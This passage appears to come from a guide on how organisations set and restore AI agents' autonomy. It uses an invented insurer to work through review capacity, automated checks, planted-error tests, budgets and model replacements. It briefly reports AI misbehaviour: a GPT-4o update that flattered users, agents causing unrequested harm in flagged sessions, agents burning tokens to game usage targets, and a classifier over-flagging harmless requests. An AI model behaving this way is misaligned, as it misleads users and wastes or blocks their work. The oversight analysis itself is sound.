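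Asking reviewers for fewer, more meaningful approvals may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. This suggests that people are still willing to object when the question is worth their time. It doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because plans may simply contain more to disagree with. The insurer might ask a reviewer to approve the AI's reasoning on a whole injury claim once, instead of each letter and payment separately.

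### Replacing scarce review or limiting AI output

Software developers disagree sharply about what to do when reviewers can't keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that people must not review their code, while guidelines from the security group OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require a person to review every change.

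The case for automated checks is strongest when we compare them with the review that people actually do. A reviewer who approves almost everything offers little protection, and hiring can't keep pace with an AI that triples its output. An automated check also works as well on the thousandth case as on the first. Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. However, the sample excluded unflagged sessions, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose the approval mode themselves.

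The best argument for limiting output is that nobody knows what the automated check misses. If the checker relies on the same outdated price list as the AI it checks, both will make the same mistake and the claim will look sound. Besides finding errors, human review makes someone answerable for the decision and keeps staff familiar enough with the work to take over later. Problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody understands, won't appear in merge or revert rates until they are hard to fix.

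Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Their results give some support to each side. Among those asked about using AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up. The interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, so the tool may not be causing the difficulty, though it evidently hadn't removed it. In addition, 47% of developers said they now did shallower reviews than they wanted, while 19% said this had become less common.

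The right response depends largely on whether the organisation can choose how much work arrives. A software team can ask for fewer changes, which immediately gives its reviewers less to check. The insurer, however, receives 1,000 claims a day whatever the AI does. If it takes claims away from the AI, staff must decide them by hand, which normally takes longer than reviewing a draft. Cutting intensity therefore helps the insurer only if other staff can do that work. Otherwise it has to add reviewers, make claimants wait or openly leave the least risky claims unchecked.

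Automated checks can also direct reviewers' attention without replacing them. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a workflow in which an AI judge screens AI workers' output before people see it. The judge returns work it rates as poor, and a person still approves everything that goes out. Screening helps when reviewers are the bottleneck, because they spend less time on bad drafts. If the AI workers are the bottleneck, screening can reduce total output, because they have to redo good drafts that the judge wrongly rejected. Lin and Zhang conclude that a judge can be worth using one month and bypassing the next, even if its error rates stay the same.

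The insurer can't review all 200 claims in group C, so it could use an automated check on them. Suppose the checker flags 60% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones, and reviewers look only at the flagged claims.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Utilisation | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the 300 riskiest claims | 300 | 100% | 11.6 |
| Review groups A and B, plus flagged claims in group C | 261 | 87% | 12.0 |
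| Review all of groups A, B and C | 450 | 150% | 12.6 |

The checker is far from perfect, but using it this way catches more errors than the first arrangement and needs 39 fewer reviews. Extending it to group D would catch another 0.8 errors a day and raise utilisation to 97%. These results assume that the checker detects different problems from the first AI. The insurer can test that by running the checker on claims auditors have already found to be wrong.

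The evidence supports replacing a person's approval with an automated check for frequent, routine commands that a classifier can judge one at a time, but not for decisions such as refusing an injury claim, where no comparable test exists. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The insurer should let the AI make only as many such decisions about claims as people can carefully check.

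### Signals that reviewers are overloaded

The insurer can predict an overload from its staff roster. If six reviewers are due tomorrow and 250 claims will need review, planned utilisation is 83%. If one reviewer calls in sick, utilisation rises to 100%, and the insurer can act before a queue forms. The other useful signals come from the reviews. The thresholds below are starting points for this invented insurer, not published standards.

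| Signal | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Planned utilisation | Above 90% | Add a reviewer or drop the least valuable reviews |
| Queue age | Oldest claim has waited half a working day | The same, on the same day |
| Review time per item | More than 10% of reviews take under 2 minutes | Limit reviews per person and re-check some quick approvals |
| Planted errors caught | 28 or fewer out of 50 in a week | Cut the load, and have staff decide the riskiest claims themselves |

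Queue age is how long the oldest unreviewed claim has been waiting. It is easy to measure and responds quickly. If 450 claims a day needed review, the backlog after one day would be 150, or half a day's work, so the trigger would fire on the second day. But reviewers can keep queue age low by approving claims without reading them.

Review time per item can help catch rushed reviews. If a reviewer can carefully check 50 claims in an eight-hour day, each claim takes 9.6 minutes on average. The share of very short reviews is more useful than the average, which a few long cases can pull up. Very short reviews are a reason to investigate, though some will be short because the claim was easy. Long reviews aren't proof of care, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

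The insurer most needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it can measure by planting errors. Each week it could add 50 claims with known mistakes to the queue, at a cost of $300 and about 3% of the reviewers' time. If reviewers still catch 70% of errors, they will find 28 or fewer of the planted ones in only about one week in 40. If the rate has dropped to 50%, they will find 28 or fewer in 84% of weeks. Before restoring the old arrangement, the insurer could require a week in which reviewers catch at least 33. Reviewers who are back at 70% have a 78% chance of passing, compared with less than 2% for those still at 50%.

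The planted claims must resemble the AI's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and the result will overstate how well they catch real ones. Auditors can create planted claims by reusing errors they have found in past claims. The software must also block payment on any planted claim, even if every reviewer approves it.

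## Budget: when cost should change the amount of AI work

The invented insurer pays its AI vendor $0.50 for an average claim, or $500 a day. That bill is easy to see, but it is a small part of what the AI's work costs. A better guide to how much AI work to buy is the cost per correctly completed case:

(model use + review + rework + losses from errors that escape) ÷ cases decided correctly

Rework is the staff time spent correcting the errors that reviewers catch, say $10 per error. The table uses the 250 reviews a day that the cost rule selects.

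| Item | Calculation | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 1,000 claims × $0.50 | $500 |
| Review | 250 reviews × $6 | $1,500 |
| Rework | 11.2 caught errors × $10 | $112 |
| Escaped errors | 8.8 errors × $400 | $3,520 |
| Total | | $5,632 |

The 991.2 correct decisions therefore cost $5.68 each. Model use makes up 9% of the total, and escaped errors more than 60%.

Simpler measures leave out the largest cost, which comes from wrong answers that nobody catches. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. This suits work where a wrong answer is obvious and the AI can try again, such as writing code that must pass a test. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) adds the time people spend checking answers and redoing wrong ones, but assumes that they catch every wrong answer.

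Even without escaped errors, people's time often costs more than the model. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software agents, includes a worked example in which model use accounts for $35 of a task's $153 cost, though the inputs are assumptions. *From Code to Requirements* (2026) describes agents that extract business rules from old software. For 18 services, model use cost $1.18 and human review cost $1,044, but the recurring cost the paper reports, about $0.07 per service, excludes the review.

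The insurer can take the first three items from invoices and timesheets, but it has to estimate escaped errors. An auditor who re-decides 100 finished claims a week will find only about 11 escaped errors in a quarter, and chance could easily move that number by a third. The losses from a change that clearly lowers the invoice may therefore take months to show up.

### Why the price per token misleads

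Vendors usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs more tokens or more attempts. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), the model with the lowest token price, GPT-5-nano, averaged 78 calls and 144 minutes per task, while DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 56 calls and 47 minutes. Shortening an agent's instructions doesn't always save money either. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested shorter instruction files on 40 tasks and found no saving on the bill.

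Studies of price trends disagree partly because they hold different things constant. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, in *The Price of Progress*. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. The evidence for falling costs is weakest in software engineering, the test closest to an agent's daily work, where the estimate rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all.

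In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price per token at a constant level of capability fell by about 40% a year. Most of the fall came from vendors selling new, more capable models at similar prices. Existing models became only about 7% cheaper a year, so a customer who stays with the same model saves little.

Zhu could not tell whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, because the data on how many tokens each model uses came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

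Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen much faster, by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. This estimate accounts for the tokens used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports two caveats from Epoch AI's study: developers may tune models to the tests, and real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model. Zhu's data cover too few of the same models to test Epoch AI's estimate.

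The insurer shouldn't budget for a lower bill just because token prices are falling. Its costs may fall if it moves to cheaper models that meet the same quality standard, but may rise if it always buys the best model. It could compare prices every quarter using its own cost per correct case.

### Two savings that cost money

Suppose a vendor offers a model for $0.20 a claim instead of $0.50, which would save $300 a day. If the error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, the AI makes five more errors a day. Even if reviewers check all five and catch 70% of them, an average of 1.5 a day go uncaught and cost $600. The insurer then has a net loss of $300 a day.

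That is the favourable case, because reviewers never see some claims. The table assumes the extra errors are spread across the claim groups the same way as the existing ones.

| | $0.50 model | $0.20 model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a day | 20 | 25 |
| Errors that escape | 8.8 | 11 |
| Total cost a day | $5,632 | $6,240 |
| Cost per correct case | $5.68 | $6.31 |

The model's price falls by 60%, but the cost per correct case rises by 11%. The *Cost-of-Pass* formula would instead show a fall from $0.51 to $0.21, because the only cost it counts for a wrong answer is that of another attempt.

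On these assumptions, the switch saves money only if the error rate stays below about 2.17%. A weekly audit of 100 claims can't detect such a small rise, so the insurer needs to compare both models on the same large set of claims before switching.

The other saving comes from cutting the reviewers from six to four, which saves $600 a day at $300 each. Four reviewers can carefully check 200 claims a day, but the cost rule selects 250. Either 50 group B claims a day now go out unchecked or the reviewers rush, and in both cases the AI in effect has more autonomy, although nobody decided to give it more.

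If the four reviewers were busy every minute, the 50 missing reviews would have prevented $560 in losses, slightly less than the cut saves. But no team can sustain that, as the previous section showed. At 90% utilisation they would check 180 claims, and the 70 missing reviews would have prevented $784 in losses, more than the cut saves. If an error cost $1,200 instead of $400, the loss from even 50 missing reviews would be $1,680 a day. Rushing through all 250 claims would help only if the four reviewers still caught more than 61% of the errors.

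A budget cut that leaves too little capacity for the reviews needed should therefore be a trigger. Before the cut takes effect, the head of claims should either keep the reviewers or choose which claims will go unchecked and record this as an increase in the AI's autonomy.

### Alerts, caps, routing and stopping

An alert warns a manager about unusual spending without interrupting the work. It should track spending per claim as well as the total. If a storm brings in 1,600 claims at $0.50 each, the bill rises to $800 because there are more claims. If 1,000 claims cost $0.80 each, the bill is the same, but the AI may be repeating steps without making progress. An alert set at $0.65 per claim would go off only in the second case.

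A cap per task stops the AI once it has spent a set amount, say $3, on one claim. A limit on steps or time may catch a failing run sooner. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, failed runs cost only 1.27 times as much as successful ones, but took 2.77 times as many cycles and lasted 4.07 times as long. Cost was therefore the weakest of the three signals, at least for that kind of work.

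A tight cap on computation spending can waste money. If deciding a claim by hand takes $25 of staff time, another $1 of computation is worth spending when it has more than a 4% chance of completing the claim correctly.

A limit on parallel agents controls how fast they spend money. Ten agents that each spend $20 an hour would use up the insurer's $500 daily budget in two and a half hours, possibly before anyone reads the alert.

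A cap per team protects the total budget, but teams tend to reach it on the busiest days. With a daily cap of $600, the AI would stop after 1,200 of the 1,600 storm claims. Deciding the other 400 by hand would cost $10,000, while finishing them with the AI would cost $200. A manager should therefore be able to raise the cap quickly. The software should not try to stay under the cap by switching to an untested cheaper model or skipping checks, because that would lower quality or give the AI more autonomy.

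Routing sends different work to different models. For coding, OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6* suggests using an expensive model to resolve uncertainty and plan the work, and a cheap one to carry out and test well-specified changes. OpenAI sells both models, but it sensibly advises customers to use evaluations to find where the expensive one helps. A mid-priced model isn't necessarily a good compromise. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every setting of the mid-priced Terra, either the cheaper Luna or the more expensive Sol offered a better deal.

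Easy cases seem best suited to a cheap model, but people don't check them. If the insurer sends its 550 group D claims to the $0.20 model, it saves $165 a day. Each additional error costs the full $400, so one extra error in about 1,300 claims cancels the saving. Using the cheap model is safer for steps that ordinary software can verify, such as copying figures from an invoice and checking that they add up.

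It makes sense to stop using the AI when people can do the work at a lower cost per correct case. Suppose deciding a group A claim by hand costs $25 and staff err on 1% of claims. Including the cost of those errors, a correct decision costs about $29. With the AI and a reviewer, it costs about $20 at the AI's current error rate of 10%, and would cost about $34 if that rate doubled. The two methods cost the same when the AI errs on about 17% of group A claims. If the rate rises above that and the insurer has enough staff, it should stop using the AI for group A, which lowers intensity.

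### When a cap interrupts a task

A cap can stop an agent after it has paid a claimant but before it has recorded the payment. If the agent or a member of staff then restarts the claim, the claimant may be paid twice.

The simplest protection is to check the budget before starting. If each claim may cost up to $3, the software should set aside $3 for every claim in progress and start another only if at least $3 is left. The agent should also leave payments and other irreversible steps until last, and give each payment a unique number so that the bank or payment system rejects duplicates.

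A claim that reaches its own cap should go to a person, with a record of what the agent has and hasn't finished. If the agent has changed other records, the software must either undo those changes or mark them as incomplete. Bilal and colleagues propose setting a spending or step budget for each autonomy level together with the duties to reverse changes. This makes sense because an agent that only reads records leaves little to undo.

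Cost calculations must include interrupted claims. *FilingLoop* (2026), which tests agents that review and revise company disclosures, includes unfinished tasks in its average cost and divides the total cost by the number of requirements the agents fulfilled. If 20 of the insurer's claims a day hit the $3 cap, they cost $60 in model use and $500 in staff time. Leaving them out would make the AI look cheaper and encourage the insurer to set the cap too low.

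### Companies that limited spending in 2026

Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April. Lung (2026) reported in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* that the company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool. Employees can see their spending on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the cap. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rise in AI use with more useful features for customers. Mills (2026) reported in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that by August Uber was spending less while using AI more. A company can therefore cut AI spending without cutting AI use, but these figures don't show how the cost of a correct piece of work changed.

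Some employees at the consulting firm Accenture had been spending as much as $1,000 a month on Claude. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported a new monthly limit in October. Accenture told Forbes that reports of a firm limit are "incorrect" and that the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach (quoted in Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). According to a leaked memo, the company pays $29 per person centrally, and spending above that needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget. This design is better than a flat cap because someone has to weigh the extra cost against a particular piece of work.

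Caps can also shift spending to tools that the budget doesn't track. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) describes interviews by the research firm SemiAnalysis with more than 50 business customers, whose caps ranged from $250 to about $2,000 a month per employee. Some workers wrote early drafts in Microsoft 365 Copilot because its use didn't count against their budget. At the insurer, workers who did the same could put claimants' data into a tool that the company's data rules don't cover.

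Targets for using more AI can encourage waste. At Meta, an employee ranked the 250 heaviest users, and IBTimes UK reports that some agents ran for hours just to consume tokens. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta was capping staff use and Amazon had scrapped its own leaderboard.

### Where extra money does the most good

More money should go wherever it prevents the most loss per dollar. The table compares the insurer's options when an error costs $400. It assumes the automated check from the previous section costs $0.20 a claim, plus reviewers' time on the claims it flags, and leaves out the small cost of rework.

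| Use of the money | Cost a day | Loss prevented a day | Loss prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review group A | $600.00 | $2,800 | $4.67 |
| Automated check of group C | $106.60 | $336 | $3.15 |
| People review group B | $900.00 | $1,680 | $1.87 |
| Automated check of group D | $281.60 | $336 | $1.19 |
| People review all of group C | $1,200.00 | $560 | $0.47 |

The insurer already reviews groups A and B, so it should spend its next dollar on the automated check of group C. If it had cut its reviewers to four, it should still add that check first, then restore the missing group B reviews before checking group D.

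Cheaper models change this ranking less than we might expect. OpenAI's developer forum post *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* estimates that automated review of its agents' actions will cost about a tenth as much with the cheaper Luna model. A similar price cut would raise the return on checking group D only from $1.19 to $1.84 for each dollar spent, because most of the cost is reviewers' time spent on false alarms.

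Human review is more worthwhile when errors cost more. Once the automated check covers group C, about 0.4% of the claims it doesn't flag are still wrong. Having people review the unflagged claims too saves money only if an error costs more than about $2,000.

More AI work can also improve results very little. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) added a language model to review 31% of 12,439 cases in a system that detects malicious software. The average cost of analysis more than doubled, while F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, rose by only 0.004. These results come from a single run, but an organisation could use the same comparison to decide whether an extra model call is worth keeping.

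A software team also has to choose between paying for more agents and paying for more reviewers. If its reviewers are busy more than 90% of the time and every change needs a careful check, it should pay for more reviewers first.

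## Changes of model or vendor: re-earning permission after a replacement

The insurer can choose when to replace an AI system with a cheaper model. But vendors also update, withdraw and reconfigure models on their own schedules, and governments sometimes force a change. In each case, the audits and error rates that justified the AI's autonomy apply to a system the insurer no longer uses.

| Change | 2026 case | Notice | First response |
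|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Google redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 to newer models | A public notice, but no error message | Lower autonomy if answers to a fixed set of claims shift |
| New version | OpenAI brings out GPT-6.2 Sol | Not needed if the customer can wait | Keep the old version until the new one passes |
| Retirement | OpenAI removes GPT-5 and o3 | 6 months | Start testing a replacement |
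| Suspension | Anthropic withdraws Claude Fable 5 | None | Use a substitute at lower autonomy |
| New terms or owner | OpenAI plans to end Cursor's access | 76 days | Prepare a replacement, but don't switch yet |
| New default | Claude Code starts approving actions automatically | 7 days | Fix the setting centrally |

### How the 2026 changes turned out

Google's change is the hardest to notice. From 1 December 2026, requests for two Gemini 2.5 models will go to newer ones, and TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns that answers, speed and cost will change even though customers' code will keep working. OpenAI chose a more visible method for GPT-5 and o3, though it halts the workflow. Requests for them will return an error after 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained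 further for their own purposes, will stop working on the same day.

OpenAI's recommended replacements included GPT-6.1 Sol in mid-November and GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December. A company that had just tested GPT-6.1 Sol would have had to test again before following the newer advice. A vendor can also retire a model only partially. OpenAI dropped GPT-5.5 from some of its products in 2026, but at the start of December it had set no date for removing it from the API, which other companies' software uses to access its models.

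On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone without warning. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks more cybersecurity requests and sends them to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. A customer who asks for Fable 5 may therefore get some answers from Opus 4.8, though Anthropic notifies users when this happens.

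The Cursor case shows why a customer should prepare early but switch late. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several companies. On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end the tool's access to its models on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It also withheld future models in the meantime, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

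On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, the companies agreed to keep the models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build (Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). Teams that dropped OpenAI's models in September turned out not to have needed to migrate, but any team without a tested alternative avoided disruption only by luck.

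Users could also reach the same models through their own OpenAI account or a cloud service such as Microsoft Azure, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Changing the route takes much less work than changing the model, because most of the old test results still apply if the version and settings stay the same. But it would not have helped with Fable 5, because cloud customers lost access too. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that they regained it later than Anthropic's direct customers.

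Even the prospect of a takeover can limit a software supplier's access to a model. AI Central's *Access Revoked* notes that Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. The insurer should therefore watch for news about the owners of its software suppliers as well as its model vendor.

A new default gave Claude Code more autonomy without any change of model. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on several of its plans would approve actions automatically from 14 August, citing the safety tests described earlier. Customers who had pinned a different default kept it, and Enterprise customers at first had to opt in. Other organisations had one week to notice the change before it took effect. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the same default would extend to most Claude apps. Administrators can fix the mode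 for everyone or turn automatic approval off.

Some enthusiastic users still give the AI less freedom for particular work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer who goes back to checking each action when a session involves live infrastructure, and a manager whose settings stop Claude from messaging people without approval. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the feature, so they are not a fair sample of customers, but they show that users can accept a new default for routine work without accepting it everywhere.

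### Why a better average is not enough

Suppose a new model makes 16 errors a day on the insurer's claims, compared with 20 for the old one. The insurer keeps its review rule, so people still check only groups A and B, where they catch 70% of the errors.

| Group | Reviewed | Old model's errors a day | New model's errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10 | 4 |
| B | Yes | 6 | 3 |
| C | No | 2 | 3 |
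| D | No | 2 | 6 |
| All groups | | 20 | 16 |
| Errors that escape | | 8.8 | 11.1 |

The new model makes 20% fewer errors, but 26% more errors escape review, and the daily loss rises from $3,520 to $4,440. The insurer could fix this by re-estimating each group's risk and redirecting its reviewers, but only if it knew that the errors had moved. Until then, the AI shouldn't keep permission to decide groups C and D alone.

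Reviewers also learn where a model tends to go wrong. If the old model often misread repair invoices, they will look hard at invoices and may not notice when the new model misreads policy dates. The planted errors the insurer uses to test reviewers have the same weakness, because auditors copied them from the old model's mistakes.

Prompts and software settings are also written for a particular model. TecAdmin notes that GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna don't list the "minimal" reasoning effort that GPT-5 offered, so code that requests it needs changing. Incompatible settings tend to produce an error, but a prompt that worked around a weakness in the old model may keep running without one and make the new model perform worse.

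Researchers have argued about how to measure such changes since 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the first test was prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so the drop in accuracy reflected a change in the default answer rather than a lost ability. The programming test was also flawed. The June version often added formatting marks around its code, and the test counted this as failure without checking whether the code was right. Chen and colleagues later added composite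 numbers to the first test, and the drop in accuracy was then smaller, from 84% to 51%.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the tests didn't show a loss of ability. But the formatting marks would still have broken the workflow of an organisation that passed GPT-4's output straight to another program. An insurer deciding whether to restore autonomy needs to know how the whole workflow behaves, so it should test the model with its own prompts and software.

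Vendors' own tests can miss a regression too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's automated evaluations had generally looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

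The most dramatic figures from 2026 are weak evidence. The benchmark group BridgeMind reported that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model returned, and blamed requests that went to Opus 4.8 instead. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified the results. Switching to Opus 4.8 could explain such a large fall only if that model did very badly on tasks Fable 5 used to solve, or if the test counted a switch as a failure. The report gives customers good reason to run their own tests, but not to assume a loss of that size.

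### From a fixed version to restored autonomy

The insurer begins by fixing the model version so that it changes only when the insurer decides. Vendors often offer dated versions for this purpose. Along with the version, the insurer should record the prompt, tools, settings and any fallback model, since a change to any of them can alter the results.

Staying on one version of a model doesn't prevent every silent change. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced weeks of degraded answers from Claude to faults in the systems that run its models. The insurer can watch for such problems by giving the AI the same 100 old claims every day, at a cost of $50. A model's answers vary a little anyway, so suppose an average of one decision in the 100 changes each day. Five or more would then change by chance less than once in nine months. If that many change in a day, the insurer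 should require approval for new decisions until it finds the cause.

To test a replacement, the insurer replays past claims through both models and compares their decisions with the correct ones. The correct decisions should come from independent audits, because a reviewer who started from the old model's draft may have accepted its mistakes, which would make the old model look better than it is. If staff adjust the prompt to suit the new model, they need to set some claims aside for a final test, because the adjusted prompt may work well only on the claims they used to adjust it.

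Next comes a shadow run, in which the new model decides incoming claims but its decisions have no effect. This exposes it to current prices, unfamiliar document formats and heavy traffic, which a replay may miss. Running it on every claim would cost another $500 a day at the current price. A shadow run can't show the effects of the new model's own actions, such as how claimants would respond to a confusing letter.

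The insurer then gives the new model a small share of real claims at a lower autonomy level, with a person approving every decision. Review capacity limits that share. If the new model takes 20 randomly chosen claims a day, about 5 of them would get a review anyway because they belong to groups A and B. The other 15 raise the daily total from 250 reviews to 265, or 88% of capacity. Taking 50 claims a day would use about 96% of capacity.

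At 20 claims a day, the new model handles 300 claims in 15 working days. That is enough to reveal a common fault but not to measure a small rise in errors, so evidence of a small rise has to come from the replay and the shadow run. The old model handles the other 980 claims each day and can take back the new model's share if something goes wrong.

The insurer should restore autonomy one claim type at a time, starting where the evidence is strongest and mistakes are easiest to reverse. The new model might regain permission to settle windscreen claims while a person still approves its injury decisions. The insurer should set the pass marks before it sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who wants the cheaper model can choose whichever comparison favours it.

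### What 500 replayed claims can prove

Suppose the insurer replays 500 claims. The new model fails 12 that the old one got right, and fixes 4 that the old one got wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 478 | 12 |
| Old model wrong | 4 | 6 |

The old model made 10 errors (2%) and the new one made 18 (3.6%). Two-thirds of the new model's errors were on claims that the old model handled correctly.

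The comparison depends only on the 16 claims where one model was right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. A test based on this idea, McNemar's test, asks how often 16 tosses would split 12 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction:

p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.08

The usual cut-off is 0.05, so the test doesn't prove that the new model is worse, but that is no reason to assume the two are equal. The best estimate is a rise of 1.6 percentage points, or 16 more errors a day. If the same share escaped as now, they would cost about $2,800. A common approximate version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.046, which is below the cut-off, so the cut-off alone is a poor basis for the decision.

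Relying on this kind of test also rewards the insurer for testing too little. If the models differ on only five claims, the exact p-value can't fall below 0.06, even if the new model does worse on all five. A manager could make almost any replacement pass by replaying very few claims.

Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof by presuming that the new model is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. Before the test, the insurer sets a margin, the largest rise in errors it could accept. The new model passes only if the data rule out a larger rise with, say, 95% confidence. In the 500-claim replay, the upper confidence limit on the rise is about 3 percentage points, so the new model would fail with a margin of 0.5 or even 2 points.

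A smaller margin needs many more claims. If the models are in fact equally good, and one is right where the other is wrong on 3.2% of claims, as in the replay, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly:

n = 6.2 × 0.032 / margin²

| Margin | Claims needed | Days of claims | Extra loss if errors rise by the full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 2,000 | 2 | $1,760 a day |
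| 0.5 points | about 8,000 | 8 | $880 a day |
| 0.17 points | about 68,000 | 68 | $300 a day |

The last row is the break-even point for the $0.20 model from the previous section. Proving this model is good enough would take 68 days of claims. For a forced replacement, when the old model is about to become unavailable, a margin of 0.5 points is more realistic.

The test would require auditing only the claims on which the two models disagree, about 256 out of 8,000, because when they reach the same decision they are either both right or both wrong. At $25 each, these audits cost $6,400, and running the new model costs another $4,000. The auditor shouldn't know which model made which decision. The test compares the models but doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so ordinary audits must continue.

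Small declines within the margin can also add up. If the insurer changes models four times and the error rate rises by 0.5 percentage points each time, it goes from 2% to 4% even though every replacement was within the margin. The insurer should compare each new model with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor. It also needs separate limits for serious errors, because these can increase even when the overall error rate doesn't.

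### How regulators treat planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get future changes approved in advance. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks that a predetermined change control plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make a listed change without another application if it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

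US bank regulators rely more on each bank's judgement. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance many banks had used as their reference. Under the new guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, in a depth that reflects how much the model matters to the bank. This also applies to vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts simpler expectations for validating vendor models among the main changes.

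The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore most of the systems discussed here. Under *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance. On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI, which creates no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy and more independent validation.

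The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets those rules. An organisation that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system can also take on the provider's legal duties. The Act doesn't set a threshold for how large a rise in errors would count as a substantial modification.

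| | FDA plan | US bank guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed before the change | The change, its tests and its pass marks | The bank's own validation policy | Changes that the provider's first assessment covers |
| After an unplanned change | Possibly a new application | Validation in proportion to risk | New assessment if the modification is substantial |
| Main limit | Only medical devices | Excludes generative and agentic AI | Sets no numerical threshold |

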